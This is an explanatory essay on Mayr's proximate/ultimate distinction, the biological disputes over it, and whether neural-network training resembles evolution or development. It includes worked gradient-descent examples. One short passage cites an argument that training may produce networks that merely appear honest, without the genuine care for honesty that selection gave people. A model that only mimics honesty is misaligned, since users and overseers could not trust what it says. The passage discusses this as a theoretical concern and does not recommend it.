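# Proximate and Ultimate Causes in Trained Neural Networks

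## Mayr's distinction and the terms needed to apply it to networks

Biologists explain an organism's behaviour by two kinds of cause. Proximate causes produce the behaviour now. They are the organism's present parts, the interactions between those parts, and whatever is reaching them from outside. Ultimate causes explain how the organism came to have those parts, which in biology means natural selection and the rest of evolutionary history. One can also look for both kinds of cause behind the behaviour of an artificial neural network, a computer system that gets its behaviour from a long process of automatic adjustment, called training, rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. It is less clear whether the distinction applies as well to networks, because its best-known version was developed for animals, with one bird as the main example.

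The Harvard zoologist Ernst Mayr (1961), in *Cause and Effect in Biology*, asked why the warbler at his summer place in New Hampshire had started south on the night of 25 August. He listed four causes and called them equally legitimate:

- An ecological cause. Warblers eat insects, and this one would have starved in a New Hampshire winter.
- A genetic cause. In the course of its species' evolution the warbler had acquired a constitution that responds to certain signals by migrating. A screech owl nesting right next to it lacked that constitution and stayed put.
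- An intrinsic physiological cause. The bird responds to shortening days, and becomes ready to leave once the hours of daylight fall below a certain number.
- An extrinsic physiological cause. A cold air mass with northerly winds came through on the 25th, and the sudden drop in temperature set off a bird that was ready to go.

The proximate causes are physiological: the state of the bird, the length of the day, and the cold. The ultimate causes are the lack of winter food and the bird's genetic disposition. Mayr called these ultimate because they have a history and selection had built them into the bird over many thousands of generations.

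Both ultimate causes need clarifying. The coming winter had not happened yet in August, so it cannot have caused the warbler to leave. The warbler left because, over many earlier winters, birds that stayed behind tended to die. Its genes, like its hormones, are in the bird on the night it leaves, so one could fairly call them proximate. The genetic cause can be split into the genes as they operate now, which are proximate, and the selection that put them there, which is ultimate. Likewise, the numbers stored inside a network are proximate causes of what it does, and the training that set them is the ultimate cause.

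Mayr tried out a definition of "cause" from the philosopher Michael Scriven: a condition that is not sufficient by itself, but without which the event would not have happened. All four causes seem to pass. Without the cold front the warbler would probably have left on some other night, and with the owl's constitution it would not have left at all. But he doubted that such definitions help much with complex systems, where often the most one can say is that many interacting factors produced the result and that this was one of them. (Anyone who has tried to say which part of a large network is responsible for an answer will recognise the difficulty.)

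Mayr thought the distinction could end some disputes. His example came from the physiologist Jacques Loeb. Earlier writers had explained the growth of a tadpole's legs as an adaptation to life on land. Then Gudernatsch found that feeding tadpoles thyroid gland makes the legs grow at any time, even in animals much too young to live on land, and Loeb used this finding to argue against the older explanation. Mayr considered the two explanations compatible, because the thyroid is a proximate cause of leg growth and the advantage of legs on land is an ultimate one.

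The terms predate Mayr's warbler example. MacDougall-Shackleton (2011), in *The levels of analysis revisited*, traces them to the zoologist John Baker, who wrote about breeding seasons in the 1930s. Baker's ultimate factors, such as the food supply, determine whether the young survive. His proximate factors, such as the yearly change in day length, are the cues an animal uses to time its breeding. A proximate factor need not directly affect survival. Day length provides no food, and it works as a cue only because it has correlated with the food supply in the past.

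The usual example of two compatible answers is that male birds sing in spring to attract mates and because their testosterone has risen. Both explanations may be true, and evidence for one is not evidence against the other. But MacDougall-Shackleton warns that two explanations can be compatible without one being proximate and the other ultimate. When a songbird hears song, a gene called *ZENK* becomes more active in the hearing regions of its brain. Some researchers think this activity reflects memories of songs learnt early in life, and others think it reflects attention. These hypotheses could both be right, and both are proximate.

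### The stored programme

In Mayr's account, a programme joins the two kinds of cause. He described the DNA of the fertilised egg as a code of information, and as the program for the "behavior computer" of the individual that grows from it. Functional biologists, who ask how things work, study how this code is decoded. Evolutionary biologists study how and why it changed from generation to generation. Peluffo (2015), in *The “Genetic Program”*, writes that proximate causes concern the expression of the programme and ultimate causes concern its writing by evolution. Peluffo also argues that the proximate/ultimate distinction follows from the programme metaphor, in which case the distinction would be only as good as the metaphor.

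The molecular biologists François Jacob and Jacques Monod published the same metaphor in June 1961, five months before Mayr. Neither article mentions the other, and Peluffo suspects a common origin. Jacob later compared the programme to a text that nobody wrote, which has been through over two billion years of proof-reading. Evelyn Fox Keller argued that the cell could equally be seen as the programme and the DNA as its data. Other critics objected that the metaphor leaves out timing, mechanical forces and the environment.

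Mayr's account includes two further claims that matter when the system is not an animal. The first is that information flows one way. Mayr wrote that if inheritance works by copying a code, it becomes "quite unthinkable" that what happens to the body in life should rewrite the DNA of the germ cells. The second is that mutations arise without any relation to what the organism needs. Selection sorts among them but does not affect which ones arise. Biologists have since disputed how far these claims hold even for organisms.

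Mayr called programmes "open" if they leave room for learning, and compared two birds. Cowbirds lay their eggs in the nests of other species, so a young cowbird may grow up with song sparrows for parents. As soon as it can do without them, it seeks the company of other young cowbirds, although it has never seen one, because it inherits a definite pattern. A newly hatched goose inherits only the capacity to acquire such a pattern, and will accept as its parent the first moving thing it can follow, preferably one that calls. Even the goose's programme has limits, since inheritance partly determines what an animal can learn, at what age, and how long it remembers.

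The cowbird case has turned out to be more complicated than this. Louder, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2019), in *An Acoustic Password Enhances Auditory Learning in Juvenile Brood Parasitic Cowbirds*, hand-raised young cowbirds away from all adults and played them canary song. Three males heard the song followed by the "chatter" call of a female cowbird, and four heard it followed by a dove's coo. After 30 days the chatter group sang more like canaries than the coo group, although the imitation was modest. Eight young females heard one canary song paired with the chatter call and another paired with the coo. The researchers then measured six genes whose activity drops when a songbird hears a song it already knows. Four of the six were clearly less active after the song paired with the chatter call.

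These samples are tiny, but they suggest that the cowbird inherits a response to one particular call, which then steers what it learns and from whom. That would make the cowbird much more like the goose than Mayr described. His general point, that inherited programmes differ in how much they specify, does not depend on this example.

### "How come?" and "what for?"

Mayr noted that "why" is ambiguous. It can mean "how come?", a question about history, or "what for?", a question about purpose. He held that evolutionary biologists mean "how come?" when they ask why.

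Mayr still had to explain why living things seem to act with purpose. Earlier thinkers had attributed this to a vital force, which he dismissed as replacing one unknown with another. He argued that an individual can act purposefully if it carries a programme, as do a migrating bird, an insect choosing a host plant and an animal avoiding a predator. He considered such behaviour no more and no less purposive than a computer's programmed responses to its inputs, and he reserved the word "teleonomic" for systems that act on a programme.

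Natural selection has no such programme. It is a historical process in which some variants leave more descendants than others, and it contains no description of a good wing to steer towards. Mayr argued that an organism's adaptation does not come from any purpose held by its ancestors or an outside agency. It is a result of selection that we recognise afterwards. Training fits this account awkwardly because the people who run it have purposes and choose what it rewards.

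According to Haig (2013), in *Proximate and ultimate causes*, the term "ultimate" now conflates two distinctions, one between immediate and historical causes and one between mechanism and adaptive function. Mayr stressed the historical distinction and set aside the question of function, but many of his successors use "ultimate" for function. MacDougall-Shackleton, for example, treats ultimate causes as causes only in Aristotle's sense of an end or purpose. Haig recommends giving up the term. For networks, it seems safer to keep it and start from the historical sense, because there is a record of what training happened and in what order, whereas showing that some part of a network is *for* anything takes further argument.

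Mayr did not expect a historical explanation to allow prediction. He thought the theory of natural selection explained a great deal, but that nobody looking at the reptiles of the Permian period would have picked out the undistinguished branch that led to the mammals. Breeders see similar unpredictability on a small scale when separate lines under the same selection pressure respond at different rates and with different side effects. Outcomes can also vary when species compete under the same conditions. In trials at 29 °C and 70 per cent humidity, one species of flour beetle displaced another in 55 of 66 trials and lost in the remaining 11. If training is like this, someone who knows everything about the objective may still be unable to predict which computation training will produce.

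### Tinbergen's four questions

Two years after Mayr's article, Niko Tinbergen, one of the founders of the study of animal behaviour, divided the field's problems into four kinds. He took three of them (causation, survival value and evolution) from Julian Huxley and added the fourth, development. The table applies all four to a male bird singing in spring.

| Question | What it asks | For birdsong | Usual side |
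|---|---|---|---|
| Causation (mechanism) | What in the animal and its surroundings produces the behaviour now? | Testosterone rises, and acts on the brain | Proximate |
| Development | How did the behaviour arise in this individual's lifetime? | The young male learnt the song from adults | Proximate |
| Survival value (function) | How does the behaviour help the animal survive or reproduce? | Song attracts mates | Ultimate |
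| Evolution (history) | How did the behaviour arise and change over generations? | Song changed along the line of descent | Ultimate |

Development is usually classed as a proximate cause. MacDougall-Shackleton classes it this way, and Brown (2020), in *Proximate Versus Ultimate Causation and Evo-Devo*, counts the mechanistic causes of development as proximate. On this reading, causes within one individual's life are proximate and causes across generations are ultimate.

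The boundary is less firm than the table suggests. Taborsky (2014), in *Tribute to Tinbergen*, points out that the way an animal develops has a mechanism, affects its survival and itself evolves, so development cuts across the other three questions. Tinbergen knew this, and called his classification "pragmatic rather than logical". A network is trained within its single lifetime, so someone who thinks training resembles development more than evolution could classify all of it as a proximate cause, and Tinbergen's table would support them. The definition given at the start avoids this problem for now by counting whatever gave the system its present parts as an ultimate cause, which in a network is training.

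### Weights, loss and training

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Large models have billions of them or more. The input, whether a picture or a sentence, is represented as numbers, which pass through a series of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results, applies a simple rule (replacing negative totals with zero, for instance) and passes the outcome on. The weights and the input together determine the output. In a language model, the output is a probability for every possible next piece of text, and the program around the network then usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Here, a mechanism means the parts of the network, and their interactions, that carry out a given computation.

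Nobody sets the weights by hand. They typically start out as random numbers, and training changes them step by step so as to improve some quantity, the training objective. Often this is a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones, and lower is better. For each weight one can work out how steeply the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly while the others stayed where they were. The list of all these slopes is the gradient. Gradient descent moves every weight a little way against its slope:

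new weights = old weights − step size × gradient

or, in symbols, w ← w − η∇L(w), where w stands for the weights, η for the step size and ∇L(w) for the gradient of the loss L.

A network with a single weight can illustrate gradient descent. Suppose the network multiplies its input by w, w starts at 1, and the only training example has an input of 2 and a correct output of 6. The network outputs 2. If the loss is the square of the error, it is (2 − 6)² = 16. The slope of the loss with respect to w is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16, so raising w would lower the loss. With a step size of 0.1, the new weight is 1 − 0.1 × (−16) = 2.6. The network now outputs 5.2, and the loss is 0.64. A second step takes the weight to 2.92 and the loss to about 0.03, and further steps bring the weight closer to 3. Real training updates all the weights at once, using a new small batch of examples at each step, for a very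 large number of steps.

During training, a network's weights change. When someone runs the trained network, it computes outputs from inputs, and the weights normally stay fixed. Engineers also save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints. Even an early checkpoint is a complete working network that a researcher can load, run and take apart. Evolutionary biologists can study the fossils of extinct animals but cannot observe how those animals behaved.

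Language models go through at least two kinds of training. In pretraining, the network receives a passage from a huge collection of text and gives probabilities for the next token (a word or a piece of a word). The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of about 0.7, and a probability of one in a hundred gives a loss of about 4.6. The only objective is to predict text, and any other ability the network gains during pretraining, such as arithmetic, results from training on that objective.

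Reinforcement learning usually follows. The network produces a whole answer or a series of actions and receives a score, called the reward, so this stage doesn't require a correct next token. The score might come from a program that checks whether code runs, or from a second network that estimates how a human judge would rate the answer. The update then adjusts the weights to make outputs that scored better than expected more probable and those that scored worse less probable. The weights still move in small steps along a slope, but the steps now raise expected reward instead of lowering a loss.

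When its weight is 2.92, the one-weight network described earlier returns 14.6 for the input 5. The complete proximate explanation is that the network multiplies its input by 2.92. The ultimate explanation is that the weight started at 1 and two steps of gradient descent, on an example in which 2 should give 6, moved it to 2.92. Both explanations are easy to find because there is only one weight and training took only two steps. With billions of weights and months of training, researchers can print every weight and still not know what computation the weights carry out. They can also know the objective exactly without knowing why training arrived at this computation when others would have scored as well. So for anything a large network does, researchers need to work out both how the network computes it and why training produced that computation.

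## How biologists and philosophers have disputed the distinction

Hardly any biologist disputes that how an organism works and why it came to be that way are different questions, or that answering one does not answer the other. The dispute is over Mayr's later, stronger claim that biologists can answer the "why" questions while ignoring development, the process that turns a fertilised egg into an adult. In *Cause and Effect in Biology Revisited*, Laland, Sterelny and colleagues (2011) call the difference between the questions "valid and valuable", but argue that the claim about development does not follow from it, although many biologists have assumed that it does.

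According to Scholl and Pigliucci (2014), in *The proximate–ultimate distinction and evolutionary developmental biology*, Mayr's 1961 article defended the study of whole organisms when molecular biology was booming, and he turned the distinction against developmental critics only in the 1980s. By then he was writing that the biochemistry by which genes build a body "tells us absolutely nothing" about how selection had put the genetic programme together.

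The philosopher Ron Amundson objected in 2005 that an evolutionary explanation without development leaves out part of the causal chain, because genes pass from one generation to the next only through bodies, and bodies have to develop. Scholl and Pigliucci think this objection fails against Mayr, since by the same reasoning every evolutionary explanation would also need biochemistry and physiology. They add that Mayr can hardly have forgotten that organisms develop, because he insisted that selection acts on whole organisms and not on genes. They suggest that he knew development was part of the chain but thought it explained very little.

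People often leave out real causes that are present in all the cases they are comparing. They explain a shed fire by the arsonist's match and not the oxygen, since the sheds still standing have oxygen too. Doctors explain scurvy by a lack of vitamin C without describing how the body uses the vitamin to make collagen. Whether evolutionary biologists may likewise leave out development depends on how organisms vary.

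### Two bets about variation

Brown calls the assumptions behind Mayr's stronger claim empirical "bets". The biologists who make them know there are exceptions but expect the assumptions to hold in most cases. One bet is that small genetic changes produce small changes in the phenotype (the organism's body and behaviour). If so, a record of gene frequencies captures nearly everything about how a population evolves. The other is that development produces variants in all directions about equally often, or at least that any bias averages out over evolutionary time. Stephen Jay Gould called variation "isotropic" if it is abundant, small and undirected.

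If variation is isotropic, selection explains every step of a long change, because nothing else favours one direction over another. Darwin already saw that the force of his theory depended on this. He wrote that selection would hardly be worth notice if it only meant picking out a very distinct variety and breeding from it, and that its importance came from accumulating differences too slight for an untrained eye to see.

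The usual ultimate explanation of the horse's single toe, for example, is that ancestral horses with smaller side toes (the second and fourth) survived and reproduced better than the rest. Brown objects that this takes the supply of such horses for granted. If the equine limb develops in a way that lets side toes shrink easily, then development helped determine where selection could lead, and an explanation of the single toe has to include it.

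The experimental evidence comes from amphibians. In 1985 Pere Alberch and E. A. Gale compared the toe bones of salamanders and frogs. Species within each group had lost bones in a similar pattern, but the pattern differed between the groups. Alberch and Gale then treated the limb buds of axolotl embryos with colchicine, a poison that stops cells dividing. This made the buds smaller, and they grew into feet that lacked several bones, with a skeleton nearly identical to the normal foot of a smaller species, the four-toed salamander. That species may therefore have lost toe bones as a side effect of selection for a small body, rather than because fewer bones were useful.

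The experiment shows that a smaller limb bud is enough to produce the reduced foot. It does not rule out that the reduced foot was also an advantage, though Scholl and Pigliucci put the burden of proof on those who think it was. Brown cites the experiment in discussing the horse's toe, but it did not involve horses. It makes a developmental explanation of that toe plausible but does not provide one.

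Alberch applied the same idea to dogs. St Bernards often have an extra toe on the hind foot, and poodles never do. Alberch suggested that a limb bud above a certain size forms an additional toe, and that only large breeds reach that size. He found an earlier proposal, that the toe helps in deep snow, implausible, but he had no experiment to support his own. If he was right, the case also counts against the assumption that the map from genes to phenotype is smooth, because a slight increase in size near the threshold adds a whole toe.

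Selection and development can also explain different features of one trait. The fruit fly *Drosophila biarmipes* has dark spots on its wings. The spots appeared when a pigment gene acquired new regulatory DNA that responds to proteins already present in the wing. Those proteins are laid out the same way in relatives without spots, so the layout is presumably older than the spots. Selection may well explain why the fly has spots at all, but their shape follows the older layout.

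It is harder to say how common such biases are. Laland, Odling-Smee and colleagues (2012), in *More on how and why*, call developmental bias "potentially widespread", and cite work on mammals' teeth, where a shared system of regulation lets new shapes appear only in certain directions. They also report that many traits seem to depend on a few genes with large effects, which makes the smooth map look like a less safe assumption than it did in Mayr's time. Their evidence is a collection of cases, so it cannot show what usually happens, which is what the bets are about.

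One of their cases is the repeated loss of the pelvic girdle in sticklebacks that colonised lakes left behind by the glaciers. This may have happened because one regulatory gene mutates unusually often, and a single such mutation removes the girdle. Dickins and Barton (2013) reply directly to this case in *Reciprocal causation and the proximate–ultimate distinction*, where they defend Mayr's scheme. They think it is a misunderstanding to treat natural selection and developmental bias as different explanations. In their view, such cases merely reflect differences in proximate machinery between lineages.

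Laland, Odling-Smee and colleagues (2013) reply to critics in a second article with the main title *More on how and why*, listing what each account predicts. On the standard account, mutations arise at random places and rates, usually have small effects, and differ from one population to the next, so strong selection is needed to bring separate populations to the same result. With developmental bias, the same kind of large mutation may arise repeatedly in isolated populations. Sometimes the environment may induce a new form in many individuals at once, and genetic change follows later.

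This seems a good answer, since two accounts that lead to different predictions are different explanations. It does not show that the mutation-prone gene is the right explanation for the sticklebacks. The fish might instead have carried the relevant variants into the lakes, an explanation that Laland and colleagues accept "may well be tenable". They ask only that biologists consider the mutation-prone gene explanation and not dismiss it as confusing proximate with ultimate causes.

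Svensson (2017), in *On Reciprocal Causation in the Evolutionary Process*, replies differently: standard theory already has a place for developmental bias, in the form of genetic correlations between traits. A standard equation of quantitative genetics shows how this works:

Δz = Gβ

Here β lists how strongly selection favours an increase in each trait, G is a table of how much heritable variation each trait has and how far the traits vary together, and Δz is the resulting change in each trait's average over one generation. Suppose selection favours longer hind legs but does not act directly on front-leg length, so that β = (1, 0) in arbitrary units. If each trait has one unit of heritable variation and the two vary independently, Δz is (1, 0), and only the hind legs lengthen. If they have a covariance of 0.8, perhaps because one growth process builds both, Δz is (1, 0.8), and the front legs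 lengthen nearly as much as the hind legs.

In these terms, assuming isotropic variation means assuming that G is the same in every direction, so that a population evolves in exactly the direction selection favors. Svensson is right that biologists can drop this assumption without leaving standard theory. But G shows only that two traits vary together. To explain why they do, or to predict whether they still will after a million years, biologists have to know how the legs grow. Svensson's reply therefore answers the charge that standard theory cannot describe developmental bias, but it does not support Mayr's stronger claim.

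### Where selection comes from

Laland and colleagues have a second criticism, which would stand even if variation were isotropic. Mayr's warbler suited his account partly because the bird does nothing to the winter. Migration is a response to the seasons and leaves them as they were, so nobody who explains migration also has to explain the tilt of the Earth's axis. Causes run one way, from the environment to the organism. (Even here there are complications, as Laland and colleagues mention in a note, because some birds partly learn to migrate from others.)

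Peacocks have long tails because peahens preferred long-tailed mates, and the preference evolved because variation in tails was already correlated with fitness. The tail and the preference are each part of the ultimate explanation of the other. A peahen's choice also depends on her experience as she grows up, so her development is both a proximate cause of that choice and a source of selection on tails. Laland and colleagues call this pattern reciprocal causation, in which A causes B and B later causes A.

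An organism can also form such a loop with its nonliving surroundings. Earthworms change the structure and chemistry of the soil they live in, and the changed soil alters selection on the worms, for instance on the organs that control their water balance. Selection by the soil explains why worms process soil as they do, but many of the soil's properties result from the activity of earlier worms. Biologists call this modification of the environment niche construction. Its effects can build up over generations, so that worms inherit an altered soil along with their genes.

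One can write the difference down with two equations, in the style that Richard Levins and Richard Lewontin used in *The Dialectical Biologist* (1985). Let O be the state of the organisms and E the state of their environment. In the warbler's case,

dO/dt = f(O, E) and dE/dt = g(E)

In the first equation, change in the organisms (O) depends on both the organisms and the environment (E), while in the second, change in the environment depends only on the environment. For the earthworm, change in the environment also depends on the organisms, so the second equation becomes dE/dt = g(O, E). One can no longer solve for the environment first and then work out how the organisms respond.

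When a population alters the source of the selection that acts on it, an ultimate explanation has to include where that selection came from, as well as how the population responded. "Selection by the soil" is therefore an incomplete answer for the earthworm, because earthworms alter the soil. "Selection by the winter" doesn't have this gap for the warbler, because warblers don't alter the winter. The "how" and "why" questions still remain separate, since how a worm regulates its water today is a different matter from the history that gave it the organs that do this.

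Dickins and Barton object that Laland and colleagues rely on the distinction they attack, and that standard theory already accounted for the cases they describe. The first objection is partly right, because Laland and colleagues did describe the peacock in terms of proximate and ultimate causes, and they say in their response that they never denied one can. They reject the rule that a developmental process can count only as a proximate cause. The peahen seems to be a sound counterexample to that rule, however one describes her.

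Several older lines of work support Svensson's second point. In Ronald Fisher's 1930 account of sexual selection, which later biologists turned into explicit genetic models, females who prefer long tails mate with long-tailed males, and their offspring tend to inherit the genes for both the preference and the tails. As long tails spread, the preference spreads with them and strengthens the selection for long tails. Biologists have also long studied selection that depends on how common a type is, where a type that does well when rare may lose its advantage by spreading. Even Mayr wrote in 1963 that new behaviour can take animals into new niches and so change the selection on their bodies.

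Svensson concludes that biologists study too few loops because loops are hard to study, not because Mayr's distinction keeps them from noticing loops. Researchers can also break a loop into one-way links. This generation of worms alters the soil, the soil affects which worms survive, and the survivors alter the soil again. This is good advice for research, and anyone who follows it accepts the requirement about ultimate explanations, since some of the links are things the worms did.

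Laland and colleagues respond that most of these studies track genes or population numbers and leave out development. Svensson agrees that including it would probably yield new insights. By this stage the two sides differ mainly over why biologists have neglected development. The evidence that Mayr is to blame is circumstantial. For example, reviews of how species form have generally not discussed plasticity, the capacity of one genotype to develop differently in different conditions, but the difficulty of the measurements would explain this equally well.

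A defender of Mayr can also argue that worms process soil because earlier selection gave them the ability, so selection still comes first. Niche Construction's *The evolutionary significance of proximate causes* replies that there is no reason to assume that selection begins every evolutionary episode, and that organisms also change their surroundings through by-products of their activity and habits acquired in life. Laland and colleagues say they would be wrong if development added nothing new and gave selection no direction, because their loops would then amount to repeated bouts of one-way causation. The argument about loops therefore depends partly on the argument about variation.

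Scholl and Pigliucci doubt that reciprocal causation picks out the right cases. Nearly every organism affects its surroundings to some degree, so by this test Mayr's scheme would never apply. And some cases that interest developmental biologists involve no obvious loop, such as evolution that goes in a particular direction because the available variants lie in that direction. For each case, they would ask whether evolution would have taken a markedly different course if the environment had stayed the same. Laland and colleagues could accept much of this, since they treat one-way causation as the special case in which feedback is negligible, though they expect such cases to be exceptions.

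Many advocates of reciprocal causation describe a loop in which natural selection itself is one cause and niche construction is the other. In a more recent objection, *An Emerging Dilemma for Reciprocal Causation*, Hazelwood (2023) argues that this description is incompatible with the view that selection is an emergent process, one that exists at the level of the population over and above the lives of its members. If so, advocates would have to give up one or the other. The earthworm example may survive the objection, because one can describe a loop that runs through worms, soil and the survival of particular worms without listing selection separately.

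### Cooperation and language

The dispute has practical consequences in the study of humans, where people often try to settle an argument by calling the other side's explanation merely proximate. Scott-Phillips, Dickins and West (2011) use the distinction this way in *Evolutionary theory and the ultimate-proximate distinction in the human behavioral sciences*. Some linguists explain features of language by cultural evolution. In laboratory studies, for instance, structure emerges when people pass an artificial language along and keep the combinations of symbol and meaning that are easy to learn. Scott-Phillips and colleagues consider cultural transmission a proximate mechanism, and think an ultimate explanation would have to describe how producing such utterances affects inclusive fitness (roughly, success in passing on one's genes, including through relatives).

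West and other colleagues made the same complaint about cooperation. A group of economists and anthropologists had argued that people cooperate on a large scale because they follow social norms and punish those who break them. West's group replied that this does not explain why evolution produced a nervous system that makes it rewarding to punish people.

This is a correct reply to someone who says only that people enjoy punishing cheats. But the researchers in question had proposed that norms and punishment change which tendencies are advantageous, and so create selection for cooperation. Laland and colleagues accept that the norms must have come from somewhere, perhaps from an older sense of fairness. They add that this sense of fairness is not a complete explanation either if cooperation would not have evolved without the norms. Whether the norms had this effect is a factual question,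 which labelling them as proximate does not answer.

### What the two words should separate

Scholl and Pigliucci offer a "lean version" of the distinction, in which they make no claim about development. They base it on contrastive questions, which are about why one thing happened rather than another and whose answers depend on the alternative considered. The proximate question is why a bird flies south when an otherwise identical bird, without the same neural mechanism, does not. The answer is a mechanism in the bird. The ultimate question is why one population of birds flies south when another, with a different history of selection, does not, and the answer is an evolutionary process.

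The lean version allows development to enter into both answers. An evolutionary explanation can leave development out as "gory mechanistic detail" when variation is isotropic, but must include it otherwise. Scholl and Pigliucci take an example from the biologist Mary Jane West-Eberhard, who described a goat that was born with paralysed front legs and hopped about on its hind legs. A dissection after its death revealed several changes that suited a two-legged gait, of a kind that one might easily attribute to a long accumulation of small inherited differences. If the goat had founded a lineage of hopping goats, an explanation of their anatomy would have had to start with how a growing goat's body adjusts to use.

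The lean version gives Laland and colleagues most of what they want, but they would still prefer other terms, such as mechanism, function and evolutionary history. Writers on both sides share their complaint that "ultimate" is ambiguous. Haig also wants to drop the term, and he accepts that organisms alter their environments and so the selection on them. But in correspondence with Laland and colleagues, he indicated that he sees a modest role for development, closer to turning genetic differences into bodily ones than to steering evolution.

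Defenders of the term "ultimate" disagree about whether it covers genetic drift, which is change in gene frequencies through chance. If a harmless colour variant took over a small island population by luck, Dickins and Barton would accept drift as an ultimate explanation. Gardner (2013), in *Ultimate explanations concern the adaptive rationale for organism design*, would not, because he thinks ultimate explanations concern what a feature is good for, and this colour has no benefit. The philosopher André Ariew proposed in 2003 that biologists replace "ultimate explanation" with "evolutionary explanation" and include drift, mutation and migration in it. He sees the real contrast as between causal explanations of individuals and statistical explanations of populations.

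Ariew's proposal has the advantage that biologists can ask where a trait came from without first showing that it is useful. Gardner's is attractive because of a mathematical argument by the biologist Alan Grafen, which Laland and colleagues also accept, that natural selection leads organisms to act *as if* they were maximising their inclusive fitness. This gives biologists a reason to ask what a feature is good for, but no reason to think that any animal has inclusive fitness in mind.

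Brett Calcott argued in 2013 that some good explanations fit neither of Mayr's categories. One kind, the lineage explanation, lays out a series of mechanisms, each a small modification of the one before, that leads from an ancestral trait to the present one. For the horse, it would describe the successive changes in limb development that led from three toes to one. This does not explain how a living horse's foot works, so it is not a proximate explanation. As Brown points out, it does not mention selection or populations either, so it is not ultimate in Mayr's sense.

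If anything that gave a system its present parts counts as an ultimate cause, the term covers two quite different kinds of history. When a lineage loses toes, one is the history of why selection favoured fewer toes at each stage, and the other is the history of which changes to the limb made that possible. A biologist might know either one without knowing the other.

### What a transfer to another system has to assume

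Mayr's scheme also relies on evolution being slower than ecological change. Laland and colleagues describe how ecologists long treated evolution as having happened in the past, while evolutionary biologists assumed that ecological changes were too brief to matter to evolution. Each group could then treat the other's subject as constant. Biologists now know of cases in which genetic change affects a population's size while ecologists are studying it, and the population's size in turn affects selection.

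The lean version can do without most of this. It needs a mechanism, a process that produced the mechanism, and a question about each. Someone who wants to take over the whole of Mayr's scheme, including the permission to explain a system's origin without looking at how it works, has to check five assumptions:

- The system's origin is separable from its operation. The process that built the system is not the process by which it now works, so one can describe either and still have something to find out about the other.
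- Variation is unbiased. New variants are plentiful and small, and they lean in no particular direction. Otherwise the explanation of the outcome has to include how the system generates variants.
- Causation runs one way. The system does not alter whatever selects among its variants. If it does, the explanation has to cover where the selection came from.
- The timescales are separate. The system changes so slowly, compared with how fast it operates, that one can treat its parts as fixed while studying how it behaves.
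- There is a gap between what shaped the system and what the system aims at. Selection for an outcome does not by itself make that outcome the system's goal: a warbler can respond to shortening days without aiming to survive the winter. Whoever attributes a goal to the system needs evidence about the system itself, beyond the record of what selection favoured.

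## What in a network corresponds to evolution, development and the organism

Before checking these five assumptions on a neural network, we have to decide what corresponds to evolution, development and the organism. Writers on AI have given three main answers. In the first, training is evolution, and each use of the finished network is a life. In the second, training is development, or the learning an animal does in its lifetime, and evolution is the designers' search for better architectures (ways of arranging a network's units) and training recipes. The third is a mixed view, in which the answer depends on the stage of training and on whether one follows a single model or a series of them.

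Any of these answers fits Mayr's scheme only if there is a stored programme, a population of variants, variation that arises without regard to its use, and a barrier that keeps the individual's experience from changing the programme. An animal's success affects how many descendants carry its programme, but does not change the programme itself. The barrier probably matters most, because it lets biologists treat the programme's evolution and the individual's life as separate processes.

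### Training as evolution

The linguists van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro (2026) argue in *The Darwinian mind of the machine* that training a language model is a very fast form of evolution. The training text is the environment, the need to predict it is the selection pressure, and each step of gradient descent is a small mutation. If developers also train the model on human judgements of its answers, those judgements add a second pressure, which the linguists compare to sexual selection.

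Van Oostendorp and D’Alessandro are responding to some researchers who argue that language models acquire grammar without any innate knowledge of it, so children could do the same. If training is evolution, this argument fails, because a trained model is then like a newborn with an inherited capacity for language, not like a child who has learnt a language. They add that a person would have to read continuously for about 2,855 years to finish the training text of GPT-3, a 2020 language model, and that this is closer to an evolutionary timescale than to individual learning. But the figure does little to show that training is evolution, because it still describes a single individual reading for a very long time.

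The weights make a good stored programme once training is over, since many copies can run at once and a conversation normally leaves no trace in them. (A network can still improve at a task during a conversation, without any change of weights.)

The counterpart of a biological population is harder to find. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro take it to be all the possible settings of the weights, but merely possible organisms do not compete with real ones for resources. Ordinary training repeatedly replaces a single network with a slightly altered version, which seems to fall short of their own definition of evolution as blind variation and selection in populations over generations.

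Nor is the variation blind. The starting weights are random, and so usually is the order of the examples, but the steps are not. In the one-weight network described earlier, the first step raised the weight from 1 to 2.6. A blind mutation of the same size would have been just as likely to lower it to −0.6, which gives an output of −1.2 and raises the loss from 16 to about 52. Selection would have had to try both variants and discard the worse one. Gradient descent never produces the worse one, because it works out the direction of the change from the error. (The two processes may still be alike mathematically, which is a separate question.)

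Training has no such barrier. Suppose a warbler flies a hundred kilometres past its wintering ground. If warblers evolved the way networks train, the size and direction of that error would alter every gene in the bird's germ cells, each according to how much changing it would have reduced the error. Mayr called even the general idea of such rewriting unthinkable. In training, the weights normally change in this way, adjusted directly from measured errors in the network's behaviour.

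The two processes also differ in how much information they can store. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), puts the human genome at about 750 megabytes. Whatever selection has built into the brain had to be encoded in that space, and selection could add only a few bits per generation. Gradient descent adjusts every weight directly after each batch of text. Llama 3.1 405B, the supplement's example of a large model, has 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up about a thousand times as much space as the genome.

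The supplement argues that the genome had no room for a complete guide to lying, so selection sometimes produced people who care about being honest, which was a simpler way to make them look honest. A network has room for a great many separate patterns of conversation, so training need not arrive at the same solution. This explanation of why honesty evolved is a guess, but the difference in storage between genomes and networks does not depend on it.

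Natural selection acts on genetic changes that can alter how the whole organism is put together, while gradient descent only adjusts the parameters of a fixed architecture that engineers have chosen. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro call this architecture a "digital genome". But if the architecture is the genome, training never changes the genome, so its steps cannot be mutations. Their comparison then suggests that training corresponds to development.

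### Training as development

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, defends this view in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or AI with abilities about as broad as a person's). For a program that learns to play the video game Pac-Man, Byrnes compares the human genome to the code for training and running the program, learning within a lifetime to the training, and an adult's thoughts and actions to the trained player. The engineers who wrote the code take the place of evolution, so he calls the process "intelligent design, not evolution".

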